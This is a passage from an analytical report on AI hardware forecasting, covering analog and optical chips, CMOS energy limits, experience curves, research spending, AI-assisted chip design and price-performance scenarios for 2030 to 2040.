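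That storage takes up a lot of chip area. One head needs half a square millimetre, and GPT-2 has 144 heads. The median AgentX request described earlier had 88,000 input tokens. Storing all of them for a single user of GPT-2, a very small model, would take about 6,200 mm², almost four times the processor silicon in a Rubin. Denser cells could reduce this area considerably.

Existing models need adapting and fine-tuning before they can run on the circuit. The circuit exists only in simulation, and its area estimate relies on a new kind of transistor. Volume production before the mid-2030s seems unlikely. If digital efficiency improved 1.2-fold a year for eight years, digital hardware would be 4.3 times more efficient by then.

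The work remains a useful result about attention, but it doesn't support a system-level gain anywhere near a thousandfold. The claimed savings fell from up to five orders of magnitude in the 2024 preprint to up to four in the published version.

### Reversible, superconducting and thermodynamic chips

Other devices are further from use in AI. Reversible circuits recover part of the energy of each operation instead of turning it into heat, but only when they switch slowly. Superconducting circuits have almost no electrical resistance but need extreme cold. At 4 degrees above absolute zero, even a perfect refrigerator would use 74 watts to remove each watt of heat. Thermodynamic chips use the random motion of electrons to draw samples from probability distributions, which suits some generative models better than matrix multiplication does. None of these devices is known to have run a large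 language model at competitive cost.

### How likely a breakthrough is

The best argument for a breakthrough is that digital chips use far more energy per calculation than a single transistor needs to switch. In *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems*, Mamaluy, Udoy and colleagues (2026) put the switching energy of one modern transistor at 30–50 attojoules (billionths of a billionth of a joule). A digital multiply-and-add takes 0.1–5 picojoules because it involves thousands of switching events, which an analog circuit can replace with a few movements of charge. Mamaluy and colleagues consider 1–100 femtojoules (thousandths of a picojoule) per operation a reasonable target, 100 to 10,000 times less than their figure for current systems.

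The estimate of 10–100 picojoules for current systems is too high for the newest accelerators. A Rubin rack uses about 0.17 picojoules per 8-bit operation at peak, so reaching the target would still improve efficiency 2- to 170-fold.

Two old obstacles have also become smaller. Neural networks now work with 4-bit numbers, which makes converters much cheaper, and storing a large model in flash takes eight wafers instead of the hundreds needed before. Inference with fixed weights is also a large market. Ulmann and colleagues cite an estimate that inference can account for more than 90% of energy and cost at scale, although Mamaluy and colleagues expect training to remain a very large part. AI systems that help design circuits and materials could shorten development times.

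The evidence so far suggests that analog chips will struggle to overtake digital ones. The chips measured to date have run speech recognisers, small image classifiers and older language models, and the largest gains are all simulated or projected. Digital chips already get much of the benefit of short number formats, and they can also keep more data on the chip. They also have mature software and enormous production volumes.

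Lightmatter built the most capable optical processor, but it now says it is "fully committed" to connecting chips, which counts as evidence against optical computing. According to Lightmatter's *Building What Comes Next*, the production hardware the company showed in 2025 was for optical links.

The probabilities below are judgements, not model outputs. "Moderate" means that analog, in-memory and optical chips do a substantial share of the work by 2040 and raise the performance of hardware as a whole 1.5-fold per dollar and twofold per watt. "Breakthrough" means gains of fivefold per dollar and tenfold per watt.

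| | No material gain | Moderate | Breakthrough | Weighted gain per dollar | Weighted gain per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 95% | 4% | 1% | 1.03-fold | 1.05-fold |
| Inference | 80% | 15% | 5% | 1.15-fold | 1.25-fold |

Each weighted gain is calculated by raising the possible gains to the power of their probabilities and multiplying the results, which suits a forecast that multiplies its factors. For inference per dollar, this gives 1.5^0.15 × 5^0.05 = 1.15, or about 1% a year over the 13 years to 2040. A simple average would give 1.28, mostly because of the 5% chance of a breakthrough, so a breakthrough is better treated as a separate scenario. The inference gains also overlap with those from 3D-stacked memory, since both come from reducing the time and energy spent moving data.

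## Checking performance per watt against physical limits

If analog and optical chips stay marginal, growth in performance per watt will have to come from digital chips made with CMOS, the standard transistor technology. Physics limits how many operations a CMOS chip can do per joule, which is the same measure as performance per watt. The gap between current chips and that limit shows how long the efficiency trend could continue.

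### Where the energy of an operation goes

To do arithmetic, a chip switches transistors, charges the wires between them and moves data in from memory. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, list typical energies for these steps. (A femtojoule is 1,000 attojoules.)

| Step | Energy |
|---|---|
| Leakage from one transistor in the time it takes to switch | 1 attojoule |
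| Switching one logic gate | 0.1–100 femtojoules |
| One 16-bit operation | 150 femtojoules |
| Moving one bit across a chip | 600 femtojoules |
| Reading one bit from DRAM | 5,000 femtojoules |

An H100 at its rated 700 watts uses about 700 femtojoules per 16-bit operation. Moving one bit across the chip takes nearly as much, and reading a 16-bit number from DRAM takes the same energy as 114 operations.

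Charging even short wires takes a significant amount of energy. Ho and colleagues estimate that each transistor in an H100 must charge about 240 nanometres of wire. At 2 picofarads per centimetre and 0.7 volts, that takes about 24 attojoules, not much less than the 30–50 attojoules needed to switch a modern transistor. Smaller transistors have less capacitance, but the capacitance per centimetre of wire has stayed about the same since at least 2007, so wires have taken a growing share of the energy.

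### Landauer's limit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information releases at least

E = k_B × T × ln 2

of heat, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. Ordinary logic erases information all the time. An AND gate, for example, turns two input bits into one output bit, and the inputs usually can't be recovered from it. At room temperature (300 kelvin), the limit is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 = 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A modern transistor uses 10,000 to 17,000 times as much.

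Most of that gap can't be closed, because heat makes electrons move at random. A transistor holds its state behind an energy barrier E, and the chance that random motion overcomes the barrier is roughly e^(−E/k_BT). At Landauer's limit, that chance is one half. If a tenth of an H100's transistors switch on each clock cycle, the chip performs about 1.5 × 10¹⁹ switches a second, so even a barrier of 40 k_BT would leave about 60 errors a second.

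At 100 k_BT, or 0.4 attojoules, such errors almost disappear. Mamaluy and colleagues treat this as the practical lower limit for exact logic, though neural networks can tolerate some errors and might go below it. Current transistors are still about 100 times above this limit.

### A model of the CMOS limit

Ho and colleagues add up the energy for transistors and wires:

energy per operation = N × Q + N × C × L × V²

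N is the number of transistors that switch in one operation, and each of them charges one wire. Q is the energy per switch, C the wire's capacitance per unit of length, L its length and V the voltage. The ranges describe a chip optimised for 4-bit arithmetic as far as CMOS allows.

| Quantity | Range | Midpoint on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| Switches per operation, N | 30–3,000 | 300 |
| Energy per switch, Q | 0.03–1 attojoule | 0.17 |
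| Wire capacitance, C | 0.2–2 picofarads per cm | 0.63 |
| Wire length, L | 12.5–190 nanometres | 49 |
| Voltage, V | 0.1–0.6 volts | 0.24 |

The lowest N comes from a 4-bit multiplier with about 300 transistors, a tenth of which switch in each operation. The highest N allows for control circuits and other overhead. The model leaves out leakage because FinFETs reduced it by orders of magnitude, although it would matter again at very low voltages.

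At the midpoints of the ranges, the transistors use 52 attojoules per operation and the wires use 55, which gives about 9 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule. Ho and colleagues drew many random combinations of values from the ranges and got a geometric mean of 4.7 × 10¹⁵. Their figure is lower because the larger of the two terms dominates each sum. The standard deviation is 0.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of 5, so the limit has roughly a two-in-three chance of being between 10¹⁵ and 2.4 × 10¹⁶.

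*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI could affect the economy, converts this to about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule at 16 bits by assuming that energy rises with the square of the number of bits, so a 16-bit operation takes 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one. That ratio is probably too high. BF16 multiplication takes 64 one-bit products, only four times as many as the model's 4-bit multiplier, and Rubin is 8.75 times as fast at 4 bits as at 16. A ratio between 4 and 9 would raise the 16-bit limit two- to fourfold.

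### How much headroom is left

An H100 does 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second on 700 watts, or 1.4 × 10¹² per joule, which is about 200 times below the limit. The time needed to close a gap is

years = ln(headroom) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor)

At 55% growth a year, the rate Del Sozzo and colleagues found for Nvidia's fastest data-centre GPUs, a 200-fold improvement in performance per watt from 2022 would take ln 200 ÷ ln 1.55 ≈ 12 years. At the 40% a year in Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, it would take about 16 years.

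Nvidia's 2026 chip, Rubin, moves these dates back. Its power rating was originally 1.8 kilowatts, but Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* relays a report that Nvidia raised it to 2.3. At the higher rating, Rubin does 1.7 × 10¹² 16-bit operations per joule, only 1.2 times as many as the H100 did four years earlier. At 4 bits, it does 1.5 × 10¹³ operations per joule. The years in brackets in the table are the dates for a limit five times lower or higher.

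| Starting chip | Headroom | Limit reached at 55% a year | At 40% | At 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 2022, 16-bit | 200-fold | 2034 (2030–2038) | 2038 (2033–2043) | 2051 (2042–2060) |
| Rubin, 2026, 16-bit | 170-fold | 2038 (2034–2041) | 2041 (2036–2046) | 2054 (2045–2063) |
| Rubin, 2026, 4-bit | 310-fold | 2039 (2035–2043) | 2043 (2038–2048) | 2057 (2049–2066) |

The 20% column is the most realistic, but even 20% a year may be too fast. Under TSMC's roadmap to 2029, the number of transistors that each watt can power grows by only 13–17% a year. At that pace, it would grow 3.4- to 4.8-fold in ten years, well within the headroom.

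Progress would probably slow well before it reached the limit. In *GATE*, the hardware growth rate is proportional to the remaining distance to the limit on a log scale, so it has halved by the halfway point. If the same rule applied to Rubin's 170-fold headroom, growth that started at 40% a year would average 28% over ten years and bring a 12-fold gain, compared with 29-fold if it stayed at 40%. The gain would be 9-fold if the limit were five times lower and 14-fold if it were five times higher. Uncertainty about the limit therefore affects a ten-year forecast less than it affects the date when growth ends.

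The headroom above is for the chip alone. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre at peak draws 2.44 times as much power as its GPUs, because of other processors, networking, cooling and losses in power supply. Removing all of that overhead would be a one-time gain that the CMOS limit doesn't include.

### Why real chips may stop well short

The model includes only the short wires around the arithmetic units, not the path to memory. In the training example used earlier for the roofline model, the chip does about 5,500 operations for each byte it moves. At high-bandwidth memory's 3 picojoules per bit, moving the data adds 4.4 femtojoules to every operation. That is small compared with the roughly 130 femtojoules an 8-bit operation takes on Rubin today. But at the CMOS limit, an 8-bit operation would take only 0.85 femtojoules, so memory traffic would use five times as much energy as arithmetic.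 Rubin's headroom on this task would therefore be about 25-fold instead of 150-fold. If 3D stacking cut the energy per bit 2.5-fold, the headroom would be about 50-fold.

Voltage is another obstacle. In theory, a CMOS transistor can switch at 0.036 volts, but Ho and colleagues cite tests in which real circuits were most efficient near 0.2 volts, and another analysis that puts the practical minimum at 0.5 volts. Transistors also switch more slowly at low voltage, so a buyer would need more chips for the same work, which could cost more than the electricity saved.

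The industry's 2022 roadmap, the IRDS, projects much less progress than the model's midpoints. For 2037 it projects 0.6 volts, gates 38 nanometres apart and no reduction in wire capacitance. With those values and 300 switches per operation, the wires alone would limit a chip to about 2.4 × 10¹⁴ 4-bit operations per joule, even if the transistors used almost no energy. That is 16 times Rubin's efficiency, and reaching it by 2037 would take growth of 29% a year. The IRDS projections are a better guide to the 2030s than the ultimate limit, because nobody has a manufacturing plan for most of the remaining distance to that limit.

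### From an energy limit to a price limit

Even if chips were free, users would still have to pay for electricity. *GATE* uses this to set a ceiling on price-performance:

maximum FLOP per dollar = FLOP per joule × joules per dollar

Electricity at $0.01 per kilowatt-hour provides 3.6 × 10⁸ joules per dollar. Multiplying by 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule gives 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP per dollar, which *GATE* rounds down to 10²⁴. Spreading this over a ten-year hardware life gives 10²³ FLOP per year per dollar. The starting value is 10¹⁸, from an H100 at $40,000, so hardware could apparently improve 100,000-fold.

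Most of that gain comes from the assumptions. The ceiling is for 4-bit operations and the starting value is for 16-bit ones. Using the same precision for both lowers the ceiling about 16-fold. The assumed electricity price is also a tenth of the $0.10 that *GATE* gives for today, with no explanation of how it would fall so far. Ho and colleagues point out that energy prices have fallen far more slowly than hardware prices. Epoch AI uses 8.34 cents in its cost model of a US data centre.

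Assuming a shorter hardware life raises the yearly ceiling. The calculation treats the chip as free, so the dollar pays only for electricity. A dollar spread over five years buys twice as much computation per year as one spread over ten, but the same total. The ten-year life is also hard to reconcile with the 30% yearly depreciation elsewhere in *GATE*, which implies an average life of about three years.

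| Precision | Electricity per kWh | Hardware life | Ceiling, FLOP per year per dollar | Multiple of starting value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit (*GATE*) | $0.01 | 10 years | 10²³ | 100,000 |
| 16-bit | $0.01 | 10 years | 1.1 × 10²² | 11,000 |
| 16-bit | $0.0834 | 10 years | 1.3 × 10²¹ | 1,300 |
| 16-bit | $0.0834 | 5 years | 2.5 × 10²¹ | 2,500 |
| 16-bit | $0.0834 | 3.3 years | 3.8 × 10²¹ | 3,800 |

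All of these ceilings lie within the range *GATE* allows, which extends a factor of 100 either side of 10²³. Price-performance would take 23 years to reach a ceiling 2,500 times today's level if it grew 1.4-fold a year, and 43 years if it grew 1.2-fold. The energy limit is therefore unlikely to stop price-performance from growing in the 2030s.

### When watts matter more than dollars

For now, electricity is a small part of lifetime cost. In Epoch AI's model, a one-gigawatt data centre costs $8.5 billion a year. Electricity accounts for about $590 million of that, or 7%, assuming 71% utilisation and 14% extra for cooling and other overhead. On the same assumptions, five years of electricity for a Rubin rack would cost 7–11% of the rack's estimated price.

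If electricity is 7% of lifetime cost, doubling performance per watt saves only 3.5% through lower bills. The full saving is larger because buildings, cooling and power equipment must also be sized for the power draw. If they make up 32% of construction cost, as in the $50 billion estimate used earlier for margins, about a quarter of the yearly cost depends on power. Doubling performance per watt then saves about 12%, though performance per dollar of hardware still matters much more.

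That changes when a company can't get more power at any reasonable price. How much it can compute then depends on the watts it has and on FLOP per joule, and cheaper chips don't help if it can't power them. S&P Global reports waits of six years or more for grid connections in key US markets. Knowledge Problem's *Booming AI Demand Collides With the Grid* reports waits of two to four years for large electrical transformers and nearly seven for gas turbines.

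So far, companies have found the power they need. In Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for computing capacity at a single site doubles every seven months and the record for power every ten. Power therefore accounts for about 70% of the growth, and efficiency, which improves roughly 1.4-fold a year, accounts for the other 30%. Companies can afford to pay well above the usual rate for electricity, since doubling its price would add only 7% to the yearly cost in Epoch AI's model. The main difficulty is how long it takes to build power plants and grid connections.

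Flat spending would ease the shortage. With a fixed annual hardware budget, each year's purchases need more power than the last only if performance per dollar grows faster than performance per watt. If they grow 1.3-fold and 1.2-fold a year, respectively, the power needed rises 8% a year, or 2.2-fold in ten years.

### Industry targets

AMD aims to make its AI racks 20 times as energy-efficient in 2030 as in 2024, which requires a 65% gain each year. AMD's *Advancing Data Center Sustainability* estimates a 4.0-fold gain by 2026, ahead of the 3.2-fold it had planned. The estimate is partly modelled because AMD didn't yet have full measurements for its newest chip, the MI455X. Reaching 20-fold would take another fivefold gain in four years, or 50% a year. AMD beat an earlier target, delivering a 38-fold gain from 2020 to 2025 after promising 30-fold.

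But AMD's 20-fold target combines delivered FLOP/s, memory bandwidth and link bandwidth, and it assumes that customers will move to shorter number formats, so it doesn't measure operations per joule at fixed precision. AMD assumes that the 16-bit share of inference operations will fall from 66% in 2024 to 15% in 2026, while the 4-bit share rises from zero to 40%. If speed doubles each time the number of bits halves, this change alone makes inference arithmetic 1.75 times as fast. Moving all arithmetic to 4 bits by 2030 would make it 3.3 to 3.9 times as fast as with the 2024 mix. The remaining five- to sixfold gain in arithmetic would require growth of 32–35% a year, still about twice what TSMC's roadmap offers from better transistors.

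According to Mamaluy and colleagues, the US Department of Energy has a more ambitious roadmap for microelectronics in general, with a 100-fold gain in energy efficiency over ten years and a 1,000-fold gain over twenty. A 100-fold gain over Rubin would stay below the central estimate of the CMOS limit, but efficiency would have to grow 58% a year. A 1,000-fold gain would exceed that estimate three- to sixfold, so it would require either that the true limit be near the top of the uncertainty range or that chips use devices not subject to the limit, such as reversible or analog circuits.

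## Deciding how far progress depends on research spending

The physical limits leave room for a lot of progress in the 2030s, but that progress requires research, much of which is funded by chip sales. If spending on AI hardware stops growing, research budgets may stop growing too. Price-performance could then improve more slowly at the time when growth in training compute depends on it most.

### Two views of the long trend

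Commenters under Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* disagreed about how much hardware progress depends on research spending. One argued that steady gains in hardware efficiency require exponential growth in research spending and researcher hours. In that commenter's view, if total spending on chips levels off, research by Nvidia and others will level off too, and the gains will fall to nearly zero.

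Nesov's projection keeps price-performance growing 1.4-fold a year after funding stops rising. Nesov replied that the long trend is only a concrete starting point for adjustments. People have always found it hard to say what would keep the trend going, yet it has continued. Nesov also doubted that growing production experience had been a major cause of recent progress. But semiconductor advances take many years, so the rapid build-out of 2022–2030 may not have had its full effect on efficiency yet.

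Research could keep growing even if hardware sales were flat, at least at first. Sales of phones and other products also fund work on better transistors, as a commenter in the same discussion conceded, and chip designers can spend more of their revenue on research. Nvidia's operating expenses, which include research, are only 8% of its revenue, so it could double them without selling more chips and still be very profitable.

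### Wright's law

In 1936 Theodore Wright found that the cost of making aeroplanes fell as manufacturers gained experience. In its general form, Wright's law states that cost falls by a fixed share each time cumulative production (everything made so far) doubles:

cost = a × X^−w

Here X is cumulative production, a is a constant and w measures how fast cost falls. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) estimates w at 0.85 for transistors and 0.68 for DRAM. Each doubling of cumulative production therefore coincided with a 44% fall in cost for transistors and a 38% fall for DRAM.

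Suppose an industry with w = 0.85 has doubled its annual output every year for a long time. Its cumulative production is then twice its current annual output (1 + ½ + ¼ + …). If annual output now stays flat, cumulative production grows by the same amount each year, so each doubling of cumulative production takes longer than the last.

| Years after sales level off | Cumulative production, in years of sales | Gain in units per dollar that year |
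|---|---|---|
| Before | 2 | 80% |
| 1 | 3 | 41% |
| 2 | 4 | 28% |
| 5 | 7 | 14% |
| 10 | 12 | 8% |

After ten years a dollar buys 4.6 times as many units. If output had kept doubling, it would buy about 360 times as many.

This example holds the number of units flat. If spending is flat instead, falling prices let buyers take more units every year, and progress slows less. Wright's law then gives

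growth rate after t years = g ÷ (1 + s × t)

where g is the growth rate of price-performance before spending levelled off and s is the earlier growth rate of spending. (Both are natural logarithms of yearly growth factors.) Spending on AI accelerators has been growing about 1.7-fold a year, so s is 0.53. If that spending drove all progress, price-performance would grow at about a sixth of its old rate after ten flat years.

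### Research effort

The other way to model the problem is to leave out production and link progress to research directly. Epoch AI's *GATE* model does this with a research production function:

growth rate of efficiency = θ × H^−φ × R^λ

H is the efficiency already reached, R is research spending, and θ sets the overall pace. The exponent λ measures how strongly progress responds to spending. If φ is positive, each further gain takes more research because engineers have already made the easier discoveries, while a negative φ means that past discoveries make the next ones easier.

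The history of Moore's law suggests that φ is positive. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that doubling chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. If that increase took 45 years, research effort had to grow about 6.6% a year, doubling every 11 years, to keep density growing at a constant rate.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to the word "harder". After 25 doublings, chips were about 32 million times as dense as in the early 1970s, and there is no obvious reason why the next doubling should take as few people as the first. This is a fair point about what to regard as normal, but it doesn't change the forecasting problem, because research effort still had to grow.

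If research effort stops growing and progress is proportional to effort (λ = 1), the production function gives the same formula as Wright's law with flat spending, except that s is the earlier growth rate of research effort. With s at the historical 6.6%, density growth would slow from 41% a year to 23% after ten years, and density would rise about 15-fold over the decade instead of 32-fold. That is a substantial slowdown, but growth would remain far above the near-zero rate that Nesov's commenter expected.

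So the size of the slowdown depends mostly on which kind of spending drives progress and how fast that spending was growing beforehand. The next table starts from price-performance growth of 30% a year, the low end of the historical record.

| What drives progress | Its earlier growth per year | Price-performance growth after ten flat years | Ten-year gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time alone | – | 30% | 14-fold |
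| Chip research at its historical pace | 6.6% | 17% | 7.6-fold |
| A budget growing at an intermediate pace | 20% | 10% | 4.5-fold |
| Spending on AI accelerators | 70% | 4% | 2.5-fold |

The last row is probably too pessimistic. Price-performance grew 33% a year between 2006 and 2021, before most of the boom in AI spending, so the boom can't have caused most of the long-term trend.

### What past technologies can tell us

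It is hard to tell from historical data whether costs follow time or experience. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested six formulas on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. For each year in the data, they fitted the formulas only to earlier years and compared the predictions with later costs. Wright's law, which ties cost to experience, predicted best, but a generalised Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each year, did nearly as well. A formula that combined time and experience fitted the past well but predicted so badly that they dropped it from the comparison.

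The two laws perform alike because production usually grows exponentially. If cumulative production grows at a steady rate r and cost falls at a steady rate m, the data fit both laws, with w = m ÷ r in Wright's law. For transistors, cost falls at a yearly rate of 0.498 and cumulative production grows at 0.582, so w = 0.86. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues estimated w directly and got 0.85.

Ups and downs in production would help tell the laws apart, but adding up production over many years smooths most of them out. A good fit also doesn't prove that experience lowers costs, since lower prices can increase sales.

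The Second World War provides a better test because military demand depended mostly on the war rather than on prices. Production also rose and then fell, so time and experience did not move together (INET Oxford). *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2022) found that growing experience and an independent time trend contributed about equally to falling costs.

If accelerators improved the way wartime factories did, about half of their progress would continue regardless of AI spending. But wartime factories are a weak guide to chipmaking, and that half would still need funding. It would include research paid for by the phone industry, governments and other industries, whose spending could also level off.

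Even without a change in spending, forecasts of this kind have wide errors. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk, which moves by a constant average amount each year plus a random shock. The shocks add up, and the average itself is uncertain, so the standard error of a forecast τ years ahead is

K × √(τ + τ² ÷ m)

where K is the typical size of a yearly shock and m is the number of yearly changes in the data. In their sample, faster-improving technologies also had larger shocks. For a technology whose price-performance grows 30% a year, their fitted relationship gives a K of about 0.22. With 18 years of data, the length of the record for Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, the standard error after ten years is 0.86, or a factor of 2.4. Shocks also tend to carry over from one year to the next, which raises it to a factor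 of about 3.2.

If the forecast were a 14-fold gain, the actual gain would therefore have roughly a two-in-three chance of falling between 4-fold and 44-fold. The top of that range is more than ten times the bottom, whereas the largest gain in the table above is less than six times the smallest. Farmer and Lafond found no significant bias in forecasts up to 11 years ahead, but over longer periods progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast.

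### AI in chip design

AI could offset flat research budgets by producing more progress per dollar. There is plenty of chip design work for it to do. Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026) puts the labour cost of chip design at more than $80 billion a year and reports that 53% of semiconductor companies struggle to hire engineers who know the most advanced design software.

Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens, which sell chip design software, now all offer AI agents. *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (Downing, 2026) reports that the three companies mean different things by "autonomous" and that older tools still check all their agents' work. Synopsys planned to make a platform with seven specialised agents generally available by the end of 2026, according to Downing's *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*.

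Huxiu reports that AI now helps design circuits, optimise them and check that they work as intended. It credits AI with cutting design cycles from 18–24 months to less than a year. Its main example is OpenAI's Jalapeño chip, which it says took about nine months to reach the factory. The chip took 16 months counting from when OpenAI hired the first engineers. OpenAI also had an experienced partner in Broadcom, so AI can't account for the whole saving.

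A shorter design cycle mostly gives a one-time gain. If designers finish a chip in 12 months instead of 21, buyers get it nine months earlier. When price-performance is growing 30% a year, nine months of progress multiplies it by 1.22. Growth speeds up permanently only if designers also find more improvements per year.

AI also writes kernels, the small programs that run a model's calculations on an accelerator. In *AlphaEvolve* (2025), Google DeepMind reported that its coding agent sped up one of Gemini's training kernels by an average of 23%, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The agent also removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit for a future TPU. Better kernels raise the share of peak performance a chip achieves, but they don't raise peak FLOP/s per dollar.

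Current agents are a long way from designing chips alone. In October 2026 Nvidia and the start-up ChipAgents released a test of AI chip design. The best agent, running Anthropic's Fable 5.1, scored 16.6%, according to The Information's *Nvidia and ChipAgents Launch Evaluation For AI-Powered Chip Design*. ChipAgents made the test hard on purpose, and scores on such tests can rise quickly. A shortage of training data may be a more lasting obstacle, since chip companies keep most real designs to themselves.

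### Whether better chips could speed up their own research

Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, argues in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI progress could drive further AI progress through chip technology. AI systems would design better chips, and those chips would run more and better AI systems, which would then design the next chips. Even if spending stayed flat, a company could run more AI researchers as price-performance improved.

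This loop speeds up if each doubling of research effort brings more than one doubling of price-performance, because each round then funds a larger next round. If it brings less than one, the loop slows down. The record of Moore's law looks very favourable. Over 45 years, transistor density doubled about 22 times while research effort doubled about four times, so each doubling of effort brought more than five doublings of density.

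Current returns are much lower. On TSMC's roadmap, density grows about 7% a year, so it doubles in roughly ten years. If research effort still doubles every 11 years, each doubling of effort brings about one doubling of density, which is the break-even point. The loop also needs cheaper computation, not just denser chips. Cost per transistor is hardly falling, so progress would have to come from design, where the largest past gains are hard to repeat. In *GATE*, returns fall further as hardware approaches its physical limits.

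The loop also includes steps that AI can't do on a computer. Engineers have to run trial wafers through a factory to develop a process node. Suppose a trial takes three months in the factory and one month of analysis and planning. An AI that did the analysis and planning instantly would raise the number of trials from three a year to four. Better simulations could make each trial more useful or replace some of them, but chipmakers would still have to test the final process on real wafers.

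Once a process works, the chipmaker has to order lithography machines and build a factory. *GATE* cites an estimate of 1.6 to 2.2 years from the start of construction to production. Buyers then replace their old chips gradually, because better hardware, unlike better software, doesn't improve chips already installed.

### How much to adjust a forecast

AI could make up for flat research budgets without a runaway loop if it made each research dollar 6.6% more productive every year, matching the historical growth in research effort. Suppose AI can do half of current research spending's work at almost no cost, and companies move the savings into the other half. If the two kinds of work are equally useful at the margin, research output could roughly double. That equals 11 years of historical growth in research effort, enough to cover the 2030s. But if progress depends on AI hardware spending,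 which was growing 70% a year, AI would have to double research productivity every 16 months. That is very unlikely for work that includes factory trials.

A reasonable central assumption is that AI's help with research offsets the effect of flat budgets, so a forecast of 20% annual growth in price-performance stays at 20%. If accelerator spending drives all progress and AI adds nothing, growth would average 6.5% a year over ten years. If AI doubles effective research effort at the start of the decade and budgets then stay flat, growth would average about 26% a year. Research takes years to reach products, so if budgets level off around 2030, most of the resulting slowdown would come in the second half of the decade.

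## Combining the estimates and holding spending flat

Some gains in price-performance recur every year, and others can happen only once. A forecast multiplies the two kinds together:

total gain = (1 + r₁)ᵗ × (1 + r₂)ᵗ × G₁ × G₂ × …

Each r is a recurring yearly rate, t is the number of years, and each G is a one-time gain. Only the recurring terms grow as the forecast gets longer.

### Dates, double counting and correlated errors

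A one-time gain counts only if it arrives during the forecast period. Moving training from 8 bits to 4 should yield a gain of about 1.3-fold, but Nvidia already trains large models in 4 bits, so part of that gain will probably come before 2030. Splitting it evenly between the two periods leaves about 1.15-fold for the 2030s.

The middle and fast cases below assume that margins fall after 2030, once spending levels off. In the discussion under *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov calculates that the largest possible margin cut, about 60% of system cost, would save 2.8 years out of 22.5 at 1.4-fold growth a year. If the cut came before 2030, it would speed up growth in the 2020s and make the later slowdown sharper.

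Multiplying the estimates together can count the same gain more than once. The high training estimates for faster memory, better links and specialised chips multiply to 3.5-fold (1.25 × 1.28 × 2.2), which would take a developer from 40% of peak speed to an impossible 141%. The cases below therefore use a single line for the share of peak speed achieved.

Errors need similar care. Multiplying all the low ends of the ranges for peak FLOP/s per dollar gives a ten-year gain of 0.8-fold, and multiplying all the high ends gives 25-fold. Those totals are right only if every estimate is wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, they combine as

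D = √(d₁² + d₂² + …)

where each d is the natural logarithm of the ratio between an input's middle value and the end of its range. This gives a range of 1.4- to 12-fold around a middle value of 4.1.

The errors are partly correlated. AI that speeds up research would probably improve both transistors and chip design, which widens the range. A slump in demand would cut both margins and research budgets, and those effects partly cancel. Treating the errors as independent is a reasonable approximation, but the true range is probably somewhat wider.

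### Three cases for 2030 to 2040

All cases are expressed in peak dense FLOP/s per inflation-adjusted dollar of all-in cost, at the precision developers use for training. The slow and fast cases use the low and high ends of the ranges for the one-time gains. For the two recurring rates, they use values only halfway from the central estimates to the ends, which brings the totals close to the range expected if the errors were independent.

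| Input | Slow | Middle | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per dollar, per year | −1.5% | 0% | +3% |
| Operations per transistor, per year | +5% | +10% | +15% |
| Shorter number formats, once | 1.05 | 1.15 | 1.4 |
| Cheaper networking, once | 1.0 | 1.05 | 1.08 |
| Lower margins, once | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Peak FLOP/s per dollar, ten-year gain | 1.5 | 4.1 | 12 |
| The same, average per year | 4% | 15% | 29% |
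| Share of peak achieved in 2040 (40% in 2030) | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| Delivered FLOP per dollar, ten-year gain | 1.5 | 5.1 | 18 |
| Performance per watt at fixed precision, per year | 10% | 15% | 20% |
| Performance per watt with shorter formats, ten-year gain | 2.7 | 4.7 | 8.7 |

The second line matters most and has the weakest evidence. It covers design improvements not yet identified, at constant precision. Its range is 0–20% a year because, from the H100 to Rubin, design added nothing to 16-bit speed and about 20% a year to 8-bit speed. The middle value is the midpoint, 10%, which assumes that AI's help with research makes up for flat research budgets.

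In the middle case, price-performance improves much more slowly than the historical 30–45% a year. That record includes the introduction of matrix units and a period when transistors still got cheaper at every node. Without new design ideas, the second line would be zero and the middle gain would fall to only 1.6-fold, all of it from one-time gains.

The table also assumes that everything else in a data centre gets cheaper per operation as fast as the processors do. Memory may improve more slowly. If it makes up 10% of the cost and improves at its historical 7.8% a year, the gain in the middle case falls from 4.1-fold to 3.7-fold. The cost per operation of buildings and power equipment depends on performance per watt, which roughly keeps up with processor price-performance in the middle case but lags a little in the fast case. If a third of the cost depends on power, the fast-case gain is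 about 11-fold instead of 12-fold.

Analog and optical chips are not in the table, because their probability-weighted gain for training is only 1.03-fold.

### What published forecasts project

Nesov's 2025 forecast, *Slowdown After 2028*, tracks the largest training systems. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 Nvidia A100s, with a combined peak of 7.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s at 16 bits. A site in Abilene, Texas, was due to have 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips in 2026, with about 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. Between these two systems, performance grows 3.55-fold a year, while the cost of a system grew 2.35-fold a year between 2024 and 2026. If costs kept growing at that pace, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov considers borderline plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which probably can't happen unless AI becomes far more capable.

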